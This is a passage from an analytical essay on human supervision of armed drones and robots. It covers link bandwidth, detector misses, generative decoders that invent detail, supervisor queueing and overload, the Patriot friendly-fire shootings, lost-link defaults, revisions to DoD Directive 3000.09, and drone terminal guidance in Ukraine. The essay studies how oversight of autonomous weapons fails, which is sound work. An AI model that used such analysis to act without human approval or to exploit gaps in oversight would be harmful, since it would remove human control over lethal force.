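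CERBERUS found 23 of the 40 objects and won on a tie-break. The supervisor corrected the labels of two of them and found another himself in a camera stream. The team used all 45 permitted attempts, so 22 scored nothing despite his review. Risking wrong reports was reasonable when each one used up an attempt, but the same error rate would be intolerable for attacks.

The robots could also send too many reports. The team had set its gas alarm at half the official concentration, and one robot sent 30 gas reports within five minutes. The supervisor had to handle these while directing the robots, and he scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute. The reports were short, so a faster link would not have helped him.

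The four robots of MARBLE, the team that came third, sent the supervisor 125.2 megabytes in an hour, a combined average of 278 kb/s, according to Biggie and McGuire's *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (2022). Sending complete maps every second would have taken about 5.4 gigabytes, so the robots sent only the newly explored pieces of the maps.

While preparing for the final, MARBLE added a grainy picture from each robot's front camera once a second. The pictures had the lowest priority, so each robot sent them only after its reports, status messages and map pieces. They totaled 51.6 megabytes, an average of about 29 kb/s per robot. They helped the supervisor steer through fog and find objects that the detector had missed. Biggie and McGuire do not say how many, but the CERBERUS supervisor also found one such object. A 29 kb/s stream would also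 fit under CODE's ceiling, at least for a single drone.

### What the robot never sends

The supervisor can correct a report that reaches her, but she cannot correct a report that the robot never sends. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military targets. Its detector has a recall of 90%, which means that it finds 90% of the real targets. It has a false alarm rate of 1%, so it wrongly marks 1% of everything else:

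targets found = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms = 980 × 0.01 ≈ 10

The drone therefore sends about 28 chips, which takes 9 seconds at 50 kb/s. Even a supervisor who never makes a mistake can only reject the 10 false alarms, which raises the share of reported objects that are targets from 64% to 100%. She never sees the two targets the drone missed, so recall stays at 90%.

Sending all 1,000 chips would take five and a half minutes, and reviewing them at three seconds each would take the supervisor 50 minutes. Making the detector less strict is a compromise. If it found 95% of the targets at a false alarm rate of 5%, the drone would send 68 chips, and the supervisor would see one more target and 39 more false alarms. The CERBERUS supervisor's 30 gas reports show how quickly such a list can overwhelm one person.

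Missing a bystander is worse than missing a target, because a missed target usually means that an attack does not happen. Under human-on-the-loop control, an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, and when a bystander is missed, she lacks the one fact that would have made her stop it.

Suppose a drone prepares 1,000 attacks and one bystander is present in 100 of them. A person detector with 90% recall misses the bystander in 10 of those 100. If the drone sends only the chip of the vehicle and the message "no people found", those 10 cases look exactly like the 900 in which nobody was there. The message lowers the chance that a bystander is present from 10% to about 1%, but the supervisor cannot tell which attacks belong to that 1%, however closely she examines the chip.

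The 90% is also an average, and the misses may cluster where they do the most harm. Tranzatto and colleagues' detector regularly failed on objects that were far away, in clutter, behind dust or smoke, or similar in colour to the background. A person in dark clothes under trees fits several of those conditions. A drone that looks for launchers may also have no detector for people, and would then miss every bystander.

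### Decoders that invent detail

Learned compression could send more of the scene over a low-bandwidth link. The encoder and decoder are neural networks trained on many pictures, and a generative decoder uses what it has learned to fill in what the encoder left out. Engineers call compression "semantic" when it mainly preserves what a picture shows, such as a truck under trees, rather than the exact pixels. *Generative Image Compression by Estimating Gradients of the Rate-variable Feature Distribution* (2025) describes how the encoder removes detail and a model on the receiving side reverses the compression to help restore it.

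A decoder cannot reliably restore detail that the message no longer contains. Suppose a drone shrinks a picture by replacing every block of four pixels with its average. Pixels with brightness 40, 60, 60 and 40 average 50, and so do four pixels of 50 each. The receiver gets the number 50 both times, and no decoder can tell from that number which block the camera recorded.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this reasoning to low-resolution pictures of buildings. In one example, buildings in good and bad condition look so alike at low resolution that no decoder can determine their condition from the picture alone. In another, removing a group of houses from the scene noticeably changes the low-resolution picture, so any decoder whose output is consistent with that picture will get the houses roughly right.

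A heavily compressed picture of the vehicle on the road may show that something long is standing under the trees, but not whether the cylinders on it have the even ends of rocket tubes or the uneven ends of logs. A decoder trained on civilian photographs might then draw logs, while one trained on military photographs might draw tubes. In both cases the picture would look clear to the supervisor, even though the decoder had guessed what the cylinders were.

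Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, present a system that can compress a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to as few as 16 bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 messages, so many different pictures must share each one. As the researchers reduced the data, the output stayed almost equally recognisable and natural but gradually matched the original less closely. The older methods they tested instead produced deformed objects and implausible scenes.

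Zhang and colleagues count the smooth decline as progress, which it probably is for holiday photographs. A supervisor would be safer with the breakdown, because she would notice that the picture was unreliable. At 0.008 bits per pixel, the highest rate they tested, a high-definition frame would be 16.6 kb, almost exactly the size of the chip in the table, so in the same third of a second the drone could send either a real close-up of the vehicle or a complete scene that is largely made up.

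Ordinary quality scores may not expose invented details. *HalluGen* (2025) planted false details in restored magnetic resonance scans and found that existing measures of image quality failed to catch them, though the result may not carry over fully to aerial photographs. *Flux as a Codec* (2026), which presents another generative method, warns that its decoder may invent or alter content. People reviewing a proposed attack need faithful evidence, and the paper calls its pictures unsuitable where such evidence is needed, unless somebody validates them separately.

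Generative pictures could still help a supervisor find her way around a landscape if the screen marks them as reconstructions. If the decoder starts from random noise, the ground station can also check for invented details by decoding the same message several times, since any detail that changes between versions did not come from the drone. This check can miss errors, because the decoder can make the same wrong guess every time. To examine the vehicle and the people near it, the supervisor needs pictures compressed by an ordinary encoder, even if they are small and blurred.

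### Random samples and wider pictures

A drone can send a random sample of the objects it dismissed to help reviewers find out what its detector misses, but a sample is a poor way to catch a particular mistake. In the example with 1,000 objects, the drone dismisses 972, including the two missed targets. Fifty random chips take 16 seconds to send at 50 kb/s and have only a 10% chance of including at least one of the two.

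Reviewing a random sample of the objects the detector dismissed is a good way to measure how often it misses targets. Across 100 flights, reviewers would examine 5,000 dismissed objects and find about 10 missed targets if the detector performed as its makers claimed. If they found 50, the detector would be missing far more than claimed, perhaps because the enemy had changed its camouflage. The sample has to be random because a sample of only the detector's low-confidence cases would leave out its high-confidence mistakes.

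A wider picture does more to protect a bystander than the chip, which reaches less than 3 metres beyond each end of the vehicle. At 1 bit per pixel, the 100 kb can hold a picture of 316 by 316 pixels. If each pixel covers 14 centimetres, the picture shows a square 44 metres across. With the 12-metre vehicle in the middle, it reaches 16 metres beyond each end, so it would include a child 15 metres away. Based on figures from Johnson's experiments, the supervisor would have about a 90% chance of noticing a person in the wider picture if the scene were uncluttered.

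The wider picture gives the supervisor a second chance to spot bystanders the detector missed. If the detector misses one bystander in ten and she misses one in ten of those, only one in a hundred goes unnoticed. That assumes their mistakes are independent, but leaves that hide a person from the detector will often hide him from her too. The drone should send the wider picture every time, even when its detector has found nobody, because she needs it most when the detector has missed someone.

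At 50 kb/s, the drone could refresh the chip of the vehicle every second and the wider still image every five seconds. Over the minute, that would use 2,183 of the available 3,000 kb and leave room for 49 random chips. Somebody else should look at those, or the supervisor should after the flight, because even at one second each they would take up most of the minute she has for the attack.

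## Whether a decision can arrive in time

Even a picture that arrives early may have to wait while the supervisor deals with another robot, and her answer still has to travel back to the drone. She can stop the attack only if

transmission time + waiting time + judgement time + return time < review window.

Suppose the drone over the road sends a 100 kb still over a 50 kb/s link with a quarter-second latency in each direction. The picture arrives after 2.25 seconds. If the supervisor is free and takes 10 seconds to judge it, her stop command takes effect about 12.5 seconds after the request. That leaves more than 47 seconds, enough to look at several more pictures before she decides.

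The same condition limits how much evidence the drone can send:

largest message = data rate × (review window − latency − waiting time − judgement time − return time).

With a 30-second window and no waiting, this comes to 50 kb/s × 19.5 s = 975 kb, or nine stills. But if she is busy with another robot for 25 seconds after the pictures arrive, the term in brackets is negative, and even an infinitely fast link could not get her decision back in time.

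### Parked vehicles and incoming missiles

The supervisor has up to 20 minutes to decide if the vehicle under the trees is parked and the drone has enough fuel to circle for that long. A high-definition picture takes four minutes to arrive over a 10 kb/s link, which leaves her about a quarter of an hour to study it, ask for another angle or consult a colleague. She still needs a fresh picture just before the strike in case somebody has walked up to the vehicle. The window in the original example was only a minute long because the drone was going to attack at once.

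A crew defending against an incoming missile cannot extend the time it has to decide. Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile 60 km away, approaching at 1.5 km a second. It will hit in 40 seconds. If the defending missile needs 15 seconds to reach it, the crew has at most 25 seconds to decide. If each decision takes 10 seconds, one person can judge two such missiles in that time, but not a salvo of five.

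The US Army's Patriot system defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for direct human participation. A faster data link would hardly help, because the crew sits close to the radar and the launchers. Most of the time goes into identifying what the radar has detected. An outline of a Patriot engagement from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allots 20 seconds to detecting a launch and gathering information about it, before an officer verifies it.

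### One supervisor, several robots

Waiting time grows quickly when one supervisor has to answer several robots. Suppose each robot sends one review request every 120 seconds on average, at random moments. The supervisor takes 10 seconds per judgement on average, with many short judgements and a few long ones. (Both the gaps between requests and the judgement times follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution.) With *N* robots, the average time from the arrival of a request to the decision is

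*T* = 120 / (12 − *N*) seconds,

and the share of decisions that take longer than *t* seconds is exp(−*t*/*T*).

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average time to a decision | Later than 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 12 s | 8% |
| 4 | 33% | 15 s | 14% |
| 6 | 50% | 20 s | 22% |
| 8 | 67% | 30 s | 37% |
| 10 | 83% | 60 s | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 120 s | 78% |

With ten robots, the supervisor is idle for ten minutes of every hour, yet most of her decisions miss a 30-second window because requests arrive unevenly and she cannot judge them in advance. When three requests arrive within a few seconds, the third waits about 20 seconds before she looks at it. With 12 robots, requests arrive as fast as she can judge them, and the backlog grows without limit.

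These figures leave out the delay in the data link. If sending the picture and the command takes 2.5 of the 30 seconds, the share of late decisions rises from 22% to 25% for six robots and from 61% to 63% for ten. The figures also depend on how much the judgement times vary. If every judgement took exactly 10 seconds, the average time for ten robots would be 35 seconds instead of 60.

In this model, the supervisor works through every request in order, including those whose window has already closed. Skipping expired requests would give her more time for the rest, but on-the-loop robots would carry out the skipped attacks without review.

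### Which fills up first, the link or the supervisor

Suppose the ten robots share one 50 kb/s link. Together they send five requests a minute, and the load on the link depends on how much evidence comes with each request.

| Evidence per request | Link capacity needed | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|
| Still, 100 kb | 17% | 83% |
| Larger still, 500 kb | 83% | 83% |
| High-definition picture, 2,500 kb | 417% | At most 20% |
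| Video clip, 20,000 kb | 3,333% | At most 2.5% |

When the robots send small stills, the link is idle most of the time and the supervisor struggles to keep up. Sending video clips instead would require 33 times the link's capacity. The link can deliver only one clip every 400 seconds, so nearly all the requests go unanswered, even though a supervisor who spends 10 seconds on each clip is idle almost all the time.

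The bottleneck is whichever takes longer, sending the evidence or judging it. At 50 kb/s and 10 seconds per judgement, the two steps take the same time when each decision requires 500 kb of evidence. Adding robots increases the load on the link and the supervisor in the same proportion, so the bottleneck gets worse but remains at the same step.

An armed force can therefore easily spend money on the wrong part of the system. If its robots send 100 kb stills, a radio a hundred times as fast saves about two seconds on a decision that takes a minute on average. If they send video clips, adding a second supervisor doesn't speed up the decision, because both supervisors have to wait for the same video.

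### Delayed links in the OPS-USERS simulation

In his MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) measured how link delays affect a team of four uncrewed vehicles under one operator. He used a simulator called OPS-USERS, in which the vehicles search for ten moving targets during a ten-minute mission. The operator identifies each target as friendly, hostile or unknown. An armed vehicle may attack a hostile target only if another vehicle is tracking that target and the operator approves the launch, so control of the attack is human-in-the-loop.

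In an earlier experiment with 30 people, identifying a target took 6.8 seconds on average, and sometimes more than 20. Confirming a launch took 4.0 seconds. The tasks were easy, since participants searched a map for an unambiguous picture and the software kept prompting them until they answered correctly. The 10 seconds in the queue example may therefore be too short for a vehicle half hidden by trees.

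Southern built a model of an operator that drew its response times from these measurements, and ran 3,780 simulated missions with it. He varied the delay on each link from 0 to 10 seconds, the layout of the network, and how often the software prompted the operator to update the plan. Any delay lowered the area searched and the number of targets found by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, but longer delays lowered them little further.

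Delay affected attacks much more. The share of hostile targets destroyed fell by about 10 percentage points with a 4-second delay and by 17 with a 10-second delay (Southern's text gives 15 for the longer delay, but his table of results gives 17.3). An attack requires at least four messages between the vehicles and the ground: the report of the target, the new plan, the launch request and the approval. With a 10-second delay, those four messages alone take 40 seconds. The vehicles also have to agree which of them will do what.

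The layout of the network made the delays worse. In one version, messages could travel only one way around a ring, so a vehicle's report could take 40 seconds to reach the ground. The share of hostile targets destroyed was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in this version than in a network with every link present. Removing some links between vehicles made no significant difference as long as each vehicle kept its direct link to the ground.

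The simulation measures lateness but not mistakes, because the simulated operator identified every target correctly and approved every launch. Southern also assumed that people would behave the same on a slow link as on a fast one, and he recommended testing that with human participants.

The experiment with people shows that a heavy workload can impair judgement. Participants performed worse when the software prompted them to update the plan every 30 seconds than when it prompted them every 45 or 120. They also often failed to act on chat messages telling them that certain unknown targets were friendly or hostile. Based on the participants' results, Southern set his model to act on 70% of those messages at the longer intervals, but on only 40% at the 30-second interval. An overloaded supervisor could miss a message identifying a target as friendly.

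### One person and a hundred robots

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*.

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops too far. *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to deal with it. In the queue example, each robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 110, so the fan-out is 12. The backlog also grows without limit at 12 robots. The formula gives the maximum number of robots when requests are evenly spaced, but random arrivals cause long delays with considerably fewer robots.

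Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. In November 2021, they had one user control 174 robots, 84 that flew and 90 that drove, in the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. The programme planned for up to 250 vehicles in a city.

The user could control so many robots by giving high-level commands to the swarm. An order to surround a building takes about the same effort for 50 robots as for five, but reviewing proposals to attack 50 different vehicles takes 50 judgements. The user also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* lists five roles in the human team, including a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, and field staff who launched and maintained the robots.

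A second OFFSET team measured its commanders' workload at the same exercise. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports data from 12 of the team's 20 shifts, which lasted one to three and a half hours. The swarms had up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 virtual vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the robots directly. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

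Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology (*One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*) that the commanders often crossed that threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded 3% of the time in one particularly demanding urban experiment that lasted several days.

That result is impressive for directing a swarm, but it does not show that one person could review a hundred robots' attacks in time. Three percent of a two-hour shift is 3.6 minutes, several times as long as the review window for the vehicle under the trees. Overload is also most likely when many things happen at once, which may be when several robots are about to attack.

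The measurements have weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so an ordinary soldier might find the job harder. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model, which is a serious gap for a job that consists largely of looking. The noise meter also broke down at some point in every shift.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested what happens when the number of robots changes. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy was lower when the number rose by eight or more than when it stayed the same.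 After small reductions, participants tended to report a higher workload than when the number had not changed.

Such jumps could be common on a bad link, because a group of robots that has lost contact may reconnect together, each with requests waiting. But the participants only watched for a missing drone and did not review any proposals. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of that monitoring, and real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

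*GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for engineering and operations, proposes that aircraft fly themselves while people set the mission, handle exceptions and authorise actions, much as in DARPA's CODE programme. This would remove much of the work of flying, but people would still have to answer the authorisation requests that fill the queue in the example above. If the robots become better at finding targets, they will send more of these requests.

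### Ways to get answers sooner

Several changes would help the supervisor with ten robots and a 30-second window. The table below uses the same queue model, again without the time on the link.

| Change | Average time to a decision | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 61% |
| Each robot sends half as many requests | 17 s | 17% |
| Two supervisors with five robots each | 17 s | 17% |
| Two supervisors sharing one list of requests | 12 s | 8% |
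| Robots strike 60 s later, so the window is 90 s | 60 s | 22% |
| Judgements take 5 s on average | 9 s | 3% |

Two supervisors answer sooner if they share one list of requests, because neither is idle while a request waits for the other. However, a supervisor may then get a request from a robot whose earlier pictures she has not seen, a drawback that is not included in the model. Both supervisors also need a link that reaches the robots.

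*MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for several operators whose robots have only short-range radios. The robots meet at planned times and places to pass on data, so whatever one finds reaches an operator within a set maximum delay. A robot that needs confirmation can get it from any operator. When an operator needs live video, some robots form a chain of relays, which takes them away from exploring. The team tested the system with four ground robots and two operators, and simulated larger groups. For reviewing attacks, a guaranteed maximum delay is useful only if it is well below the review window.

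**Priority ordering.** Suppose one request in five is urgent and the others can wait several minutes. If the supervisor always takes the urgent requests first, their average wait for a decision falls from 60 seconds to 20, while the average for the others rises from 60 to 70. The extra delay does almost no harm, but the method works only while most requests can wait. If all ten robots attack at once, every request is urgent and the order hardly matters. The robots must also identify urgent requests correctly.

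More decisions can arrive in time if robots send fewer requests or leave more time between a request and the action. A drone could circle once more before attacking, or send its request as soon as it detects a vehicle instead of when it begins its attack run. With ten robots, an extra minute cuts the share of late decisions to 22%, the same as with six robots and the shorter window. But a drone that waits uses fuel, gives the enemy more time to shoot at it and may lose its target, and a missile defence system cannot wait at all.

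**Faster judgements.** Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, model the reviewer as someone who gathers uncertain evidence until she has to decide. If both answers are equally likely at the start, her chance of being right after *t* seconds is

*P* = Φ(*k*√*t*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* measures how clear the evidence is. If she is right 90% of the time after 10 seconds, she is right about 82% of the time after 5 seconds and 96% after 20.

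A reviewer who hurries can make more decisions that are both correct and in time. With ten robots and 10 seconds per judgement, 39% of decisions are in time and 90% of those are correct, so about 35% of requests get a correct answer in time. With 5 seconds per judgement, the figure is about 79%. These estimates are rough because they apply the accuracy at the average time to every judgement. They also treat all errors alike, although wrongly allowing a strike on a lorry is far worse than wrongly stopping a strike on a launcher. Srivastava and colleagues propose software that advises the reviewer how long to spend on each item, depending on its importance and on what is waiting behind it.

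### Automation bias and the Patriot shootings

An answer that arrives in time may still be wrong because the supervisor has just accepted what the machine proposed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. This bias makes people watch a system less carefully and follow its recommendations without thinking.

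Ordinary experience can encourage this habit of letting every request through. In the queue example, ten robots send 300 requests an hour. If 2% of the requests are mistaken, a supervisor who lets them all through is right 294 times and wrong six times. Her 98% success rate looks excellent, even though she has stopped none of the mistakes she was there to stop.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which is human-in-the-loop, and an automatic mode, which is human-on-the-loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

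The Tornado was flying near a Patriot battery when the system mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

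The crew's trust was only one of several causes. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) links the battery's isolation to its communications equipment, so a better connection to other units might have helped. But the crew could control their own launchers and had a minute in which holding fire would probably have saved the aircraft. According to the British account, the crew decided to fire, which is closer to wrongly approving an attack than to failing to veto one.

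The loss of the F/A-18 is a clearer case of a failed veto. After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, the system then falsely reported a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, one of the launchers fired by itself once it was ready.

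The link carried his order to the batteries, and the order removed the safeguard. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. He was confused about what the machine would do next, which is a different problem from trusting its identification too much. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers that unfair because the board, unlike the officer, knew how the events had ended.

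Hawley traces both shootings to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, mostly routine drills, did not cover this. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. A general who asked Hawley to investigate described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Giving a supervisor fewer robots shortens her queue of requests, but it could also make her less alert when one comes.

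The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews. The board still recommended giving operators more control over each engagement and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. A supervisor of several robots could get similar practice during ordinary exercises if she were sent six deliberately false requests an hour. At 10 seconds each, they would take one minute of each hour and show how many mistakes she stops.

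## What the robot does when no answer comes

Practice with false requests helps only if the supervisor's answers reach the robot. Sometimes no answer arrives because she is busy with another robot, she cannot decide, or the link has failed. The robot then follows the rule its operators have set for such cases.

### Two rules for silence

A robot under human-in-the-loop control acts only if a person approves, while a robot under human-on-the-loop control acts unless a person stops it.

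Suppose the vehicle under the trees is a timber lorry that the drone's detector has marked as a rocket launcher. The supervisor receives a clear picture, sees logs, and answers no. If the link is working, the driver lives under either rule. But if a jammer cuts the link before her answer gets through, the drone keeps circling under the approval rule, whereas under the veto rule it treats silence as permission and kills the driver.

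The detector in the earlier example reported 18 real targets and 10 harmless objects per flight, so in ten flights it would report 180 and 100. Suppose the supervisor judges every report correctly, but the link fails in one review window out of five:

| Result over ten flights | Approval rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reported targets that escape | 36 | 0 |
| Harmless objects the drone attacks | 0 | 20 |

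With a perfect link, all four numbers would be zero. A military that tests its drones only where reception is good would therefore see no difference between the rules.

In the example, link failures are random, but an enemy jams on purpose. Under the approval rule, a jammer beside a launcher protects it, so more than a fifth of the launchers would probably escape. Under the veto rule, the jammer doesn't protect the launcher, and it stops the supervisor from vetoing an attack on any lorry nearby.

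A drone can also combine the two rules by following the veto rule while the link works and switching to the approval rule when it fails. A busy supervisor then does not hold up every attack, and the drone does not treat her silence as permission when the link is jammed. This works only if the drone detects the failure before it strikes.

### Defaults for a lost link

A robot needs a programmed default for a lost link. The main options are these:

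| Default | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot does no further harm by moving or firing | The enemy captures it, or its battery runs out |
| Return to base | The robot may survive | Any jammer can send it home |
| Keep moving without using force | It can finish a search or regain the link | It may crash or get lost with nobody to help |
| Finish an approved task | A person chose the target | The scene may have changed since |
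| Continue with full authority | Jamming does not end the mission | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Stopping is easiest for a ground robot, although it may block a road. A quadcopter can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. To return, a drone has to know where it is, which is difficult if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. Enemy observers may also follow it back to its crew.

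A drone that keeps moving may get its link back. If it has dropped below the radio horizon, it can climb until the antennas have a clear path again. Climbing helps much less against a strong jammer nearby, and it makes the drone easier to shoot down.

If the drone finishes an approved attack, a person has at least chosen the target. But if trees hide the target vehicle for 30 seconds while it drives at 54 km/h, it could be anywhere within 450 metres of where it was last seen, an area of about 0.64 square kilometres. If two similar trucks then come out of the trees, the software has to pick one, and nobody has approved that choice. An approval could therefore expire after a set time, or once the drone has lost sight of the target for more than a few seconds.

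A drone with full authority keeps choosing its own targets, as the CODE aircraft did in their tests without communications. One faulty drone can make only as many mistaken attacks as its weapons allow, which is one if it explodes on impact and four if it carries four missiles. But a fault in the detector would probably affect every drone that runs the same software.

The best default also depends on how much harm inaction could do. If a missile-defence battery holds its fire when the link is lost, an incoming missile may kill its crew within seconds. If a drone holds its fire and a launcher escapes, the launcher may also kill people later, but somebody may get another chance to attack it first. One robot can have different defaults for different functions, such as full authority to avoid obstacles and no authority to fire.

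### Limits set before launch

An armed force can limit in advance what kinds of target a robot may attack, where, and for how long. These limits still apply when the link is down because they are stored on the robot.

A time limit reduces the number of harmless objects the detector can mistake for targets. If it wrongly marks a fraction *f* of them, and *n* pass by, the chance of at least one false target is

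*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose 60 timber lorries an hour use the road, and the detector wrongly marks 1% of them as targets. In ten minutes without a link, 10 lorries pass and the chance of at least one false target is about 10%. In an hour it is 45%, and in five hours 95%. A smaller search area also lowers the chance if it contains fewer lorries.

A limit on target type gives less protection than it seems to. The detector that mistakes a lorry for a launcher also decides whether the vehicle falls under "launchers only", so the limit does not catch its mistake. An area limit depends on the drone's navigation, which an enemy can mislead with false satellite signals. A time limit needs only a working clock. The old Harpy drone had a better kind of target limit, because it looked for radar transmissions, which timber lorries do not emit. (Civilian airports do.)

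An article in War on the Rocks calls the language of loops misleading because it implies continuous oversight that even many existing weapons lack. The article predicts unreliable communications in a Pacific war and argues that people exercise their judgement mainly when they authorise force before launch. That is true of a missile that flies for a minute at a target someone has just seen, but it is much less convincing for a drone that searches a road for five hours, because whoever launched it could not know which vehicles would come along.

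The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A drone that keeps attacking after losing its link could therefore comply if its limits were tight enough for the circumstances.

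Under the definitions in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or a particular model of target. An order to attack any launcher of a certain model within a certain area during the next ten minutes therefore does not count as an operator's selection of targets, and a drone that carries it out is an autonomous weapon system, however narrow the limits of area and time.

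### What Directive 3000.09 requires

When communications were "degraded or lost", the original 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone could finish an approved attack but not start a new one. The rule remained after the administrative changes of 2017.

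The 2023 version leaves it out. Several other provisions that matter for a lost link changed as well:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not engage newly selected targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
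| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases, or on board crewed platforms | Also networked defence, and defence of uncrewed vehicles |

Part of the old rule survives indirectly. A semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A drone with a mode for choosing its own targets after losing the link needs the Pentagon's senior review. The drafters may therefore have considered the old sentence redundant.

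The 2012 rule was still more useful to testers, because they could check it by cutting the link and watching whether the drone attacked a new target. The 2023 text requires tests against realistic enemy countermeasures, which should include jamming, but it does not specify how a weapon must behave when the link fails. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on what the weapon "is intended to" engage, whereas the 2012 rule covered the weapon's actual behavior.

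The deletion changed little for weapons under a veto rule, because the 2012 sentence applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. Neither version specifies what an operator-supervised autonomous weapon must do when it loses its link. But the 2023 text exempts more of these weapons from senior review, including some located away from the base they defend. The supervisors of those distant weapons are more likely to depend on a data link than a crew beside its launcher is.

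The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the rule stricter. A drone with a dead link can seek input without getting any. The 2023 wording requires it to obtain that input before continuing, so without a link it must break off. This rule applies only when the drone cannot stay within its operators' intentions on time, area and other constraints, so a lost link alone does not trigger it unless the operators have made a working link one of the conditions for attacking.

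Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that both texts list jamming as a cause of failure. The Pentagon wants weapons designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements from such failures to an acceptable level. But the 2023 definition adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The directive therefore does not require every weapon to hold its fire when the link fails.

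Lawfare called the 2023 update "substantively not that different from the original". That is a reasonable description of the review process, but it doesn't account for the missing rule on lost communications.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the next update, requires the armed forces to adopt AI that is "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor can do neither if her drone continues with full authority after the link fails. The memorandum does not mention lost links, and it provides for a classified annex, so the public may never see a detailed rule. A revision issued since September 2026 could have restored the 2012 sentence or dealt with lost links differently.

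### Final-approach guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, many small attack drones lose their video in the last seconds of flight because they drop below the radio horizon and come close to the jammers protecting the target. Final-approach guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link.

The pilot flies the drone by live video and places a marker on the target while she can still see it. The software stores the patch of the image inside the marker. In each new frame, it finds the area that best matches the patch, and it updates the patch as the target grows larger in the picture. It steers the drone toward that area until impact. If the link fails, the tracking and steering continue because they need only the drone's own camera, computer and motors. The drone is finishing an approved task, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this kind of guidance as long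 as an operator chose the target.

The pilot has to choose how early to hand over. Suppose the drone has a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view and flies at 90 km/h. At 500 metres, 20 seconds before impact, a vehicle 3 metres high appears only about 2 pixels high, which by Johnson's figures gives a 50% chance of detecting that something is there. The vehicle reaches 8 pixels, enough for a 50% chance of recognising its type, at 120 metres, less than five seconds before impact. By then the jammer may already have cut the video. A pilot who locks on early therefore needs another way to identify the target, such as a reconnaissance drone with a better camera.

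The software matches patterns of brightness or colour and does not itself identify the target. If smoke or a tree hides the vehicle, the marker can jump to a similar patch beside it. The software will also keep tracking a man who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

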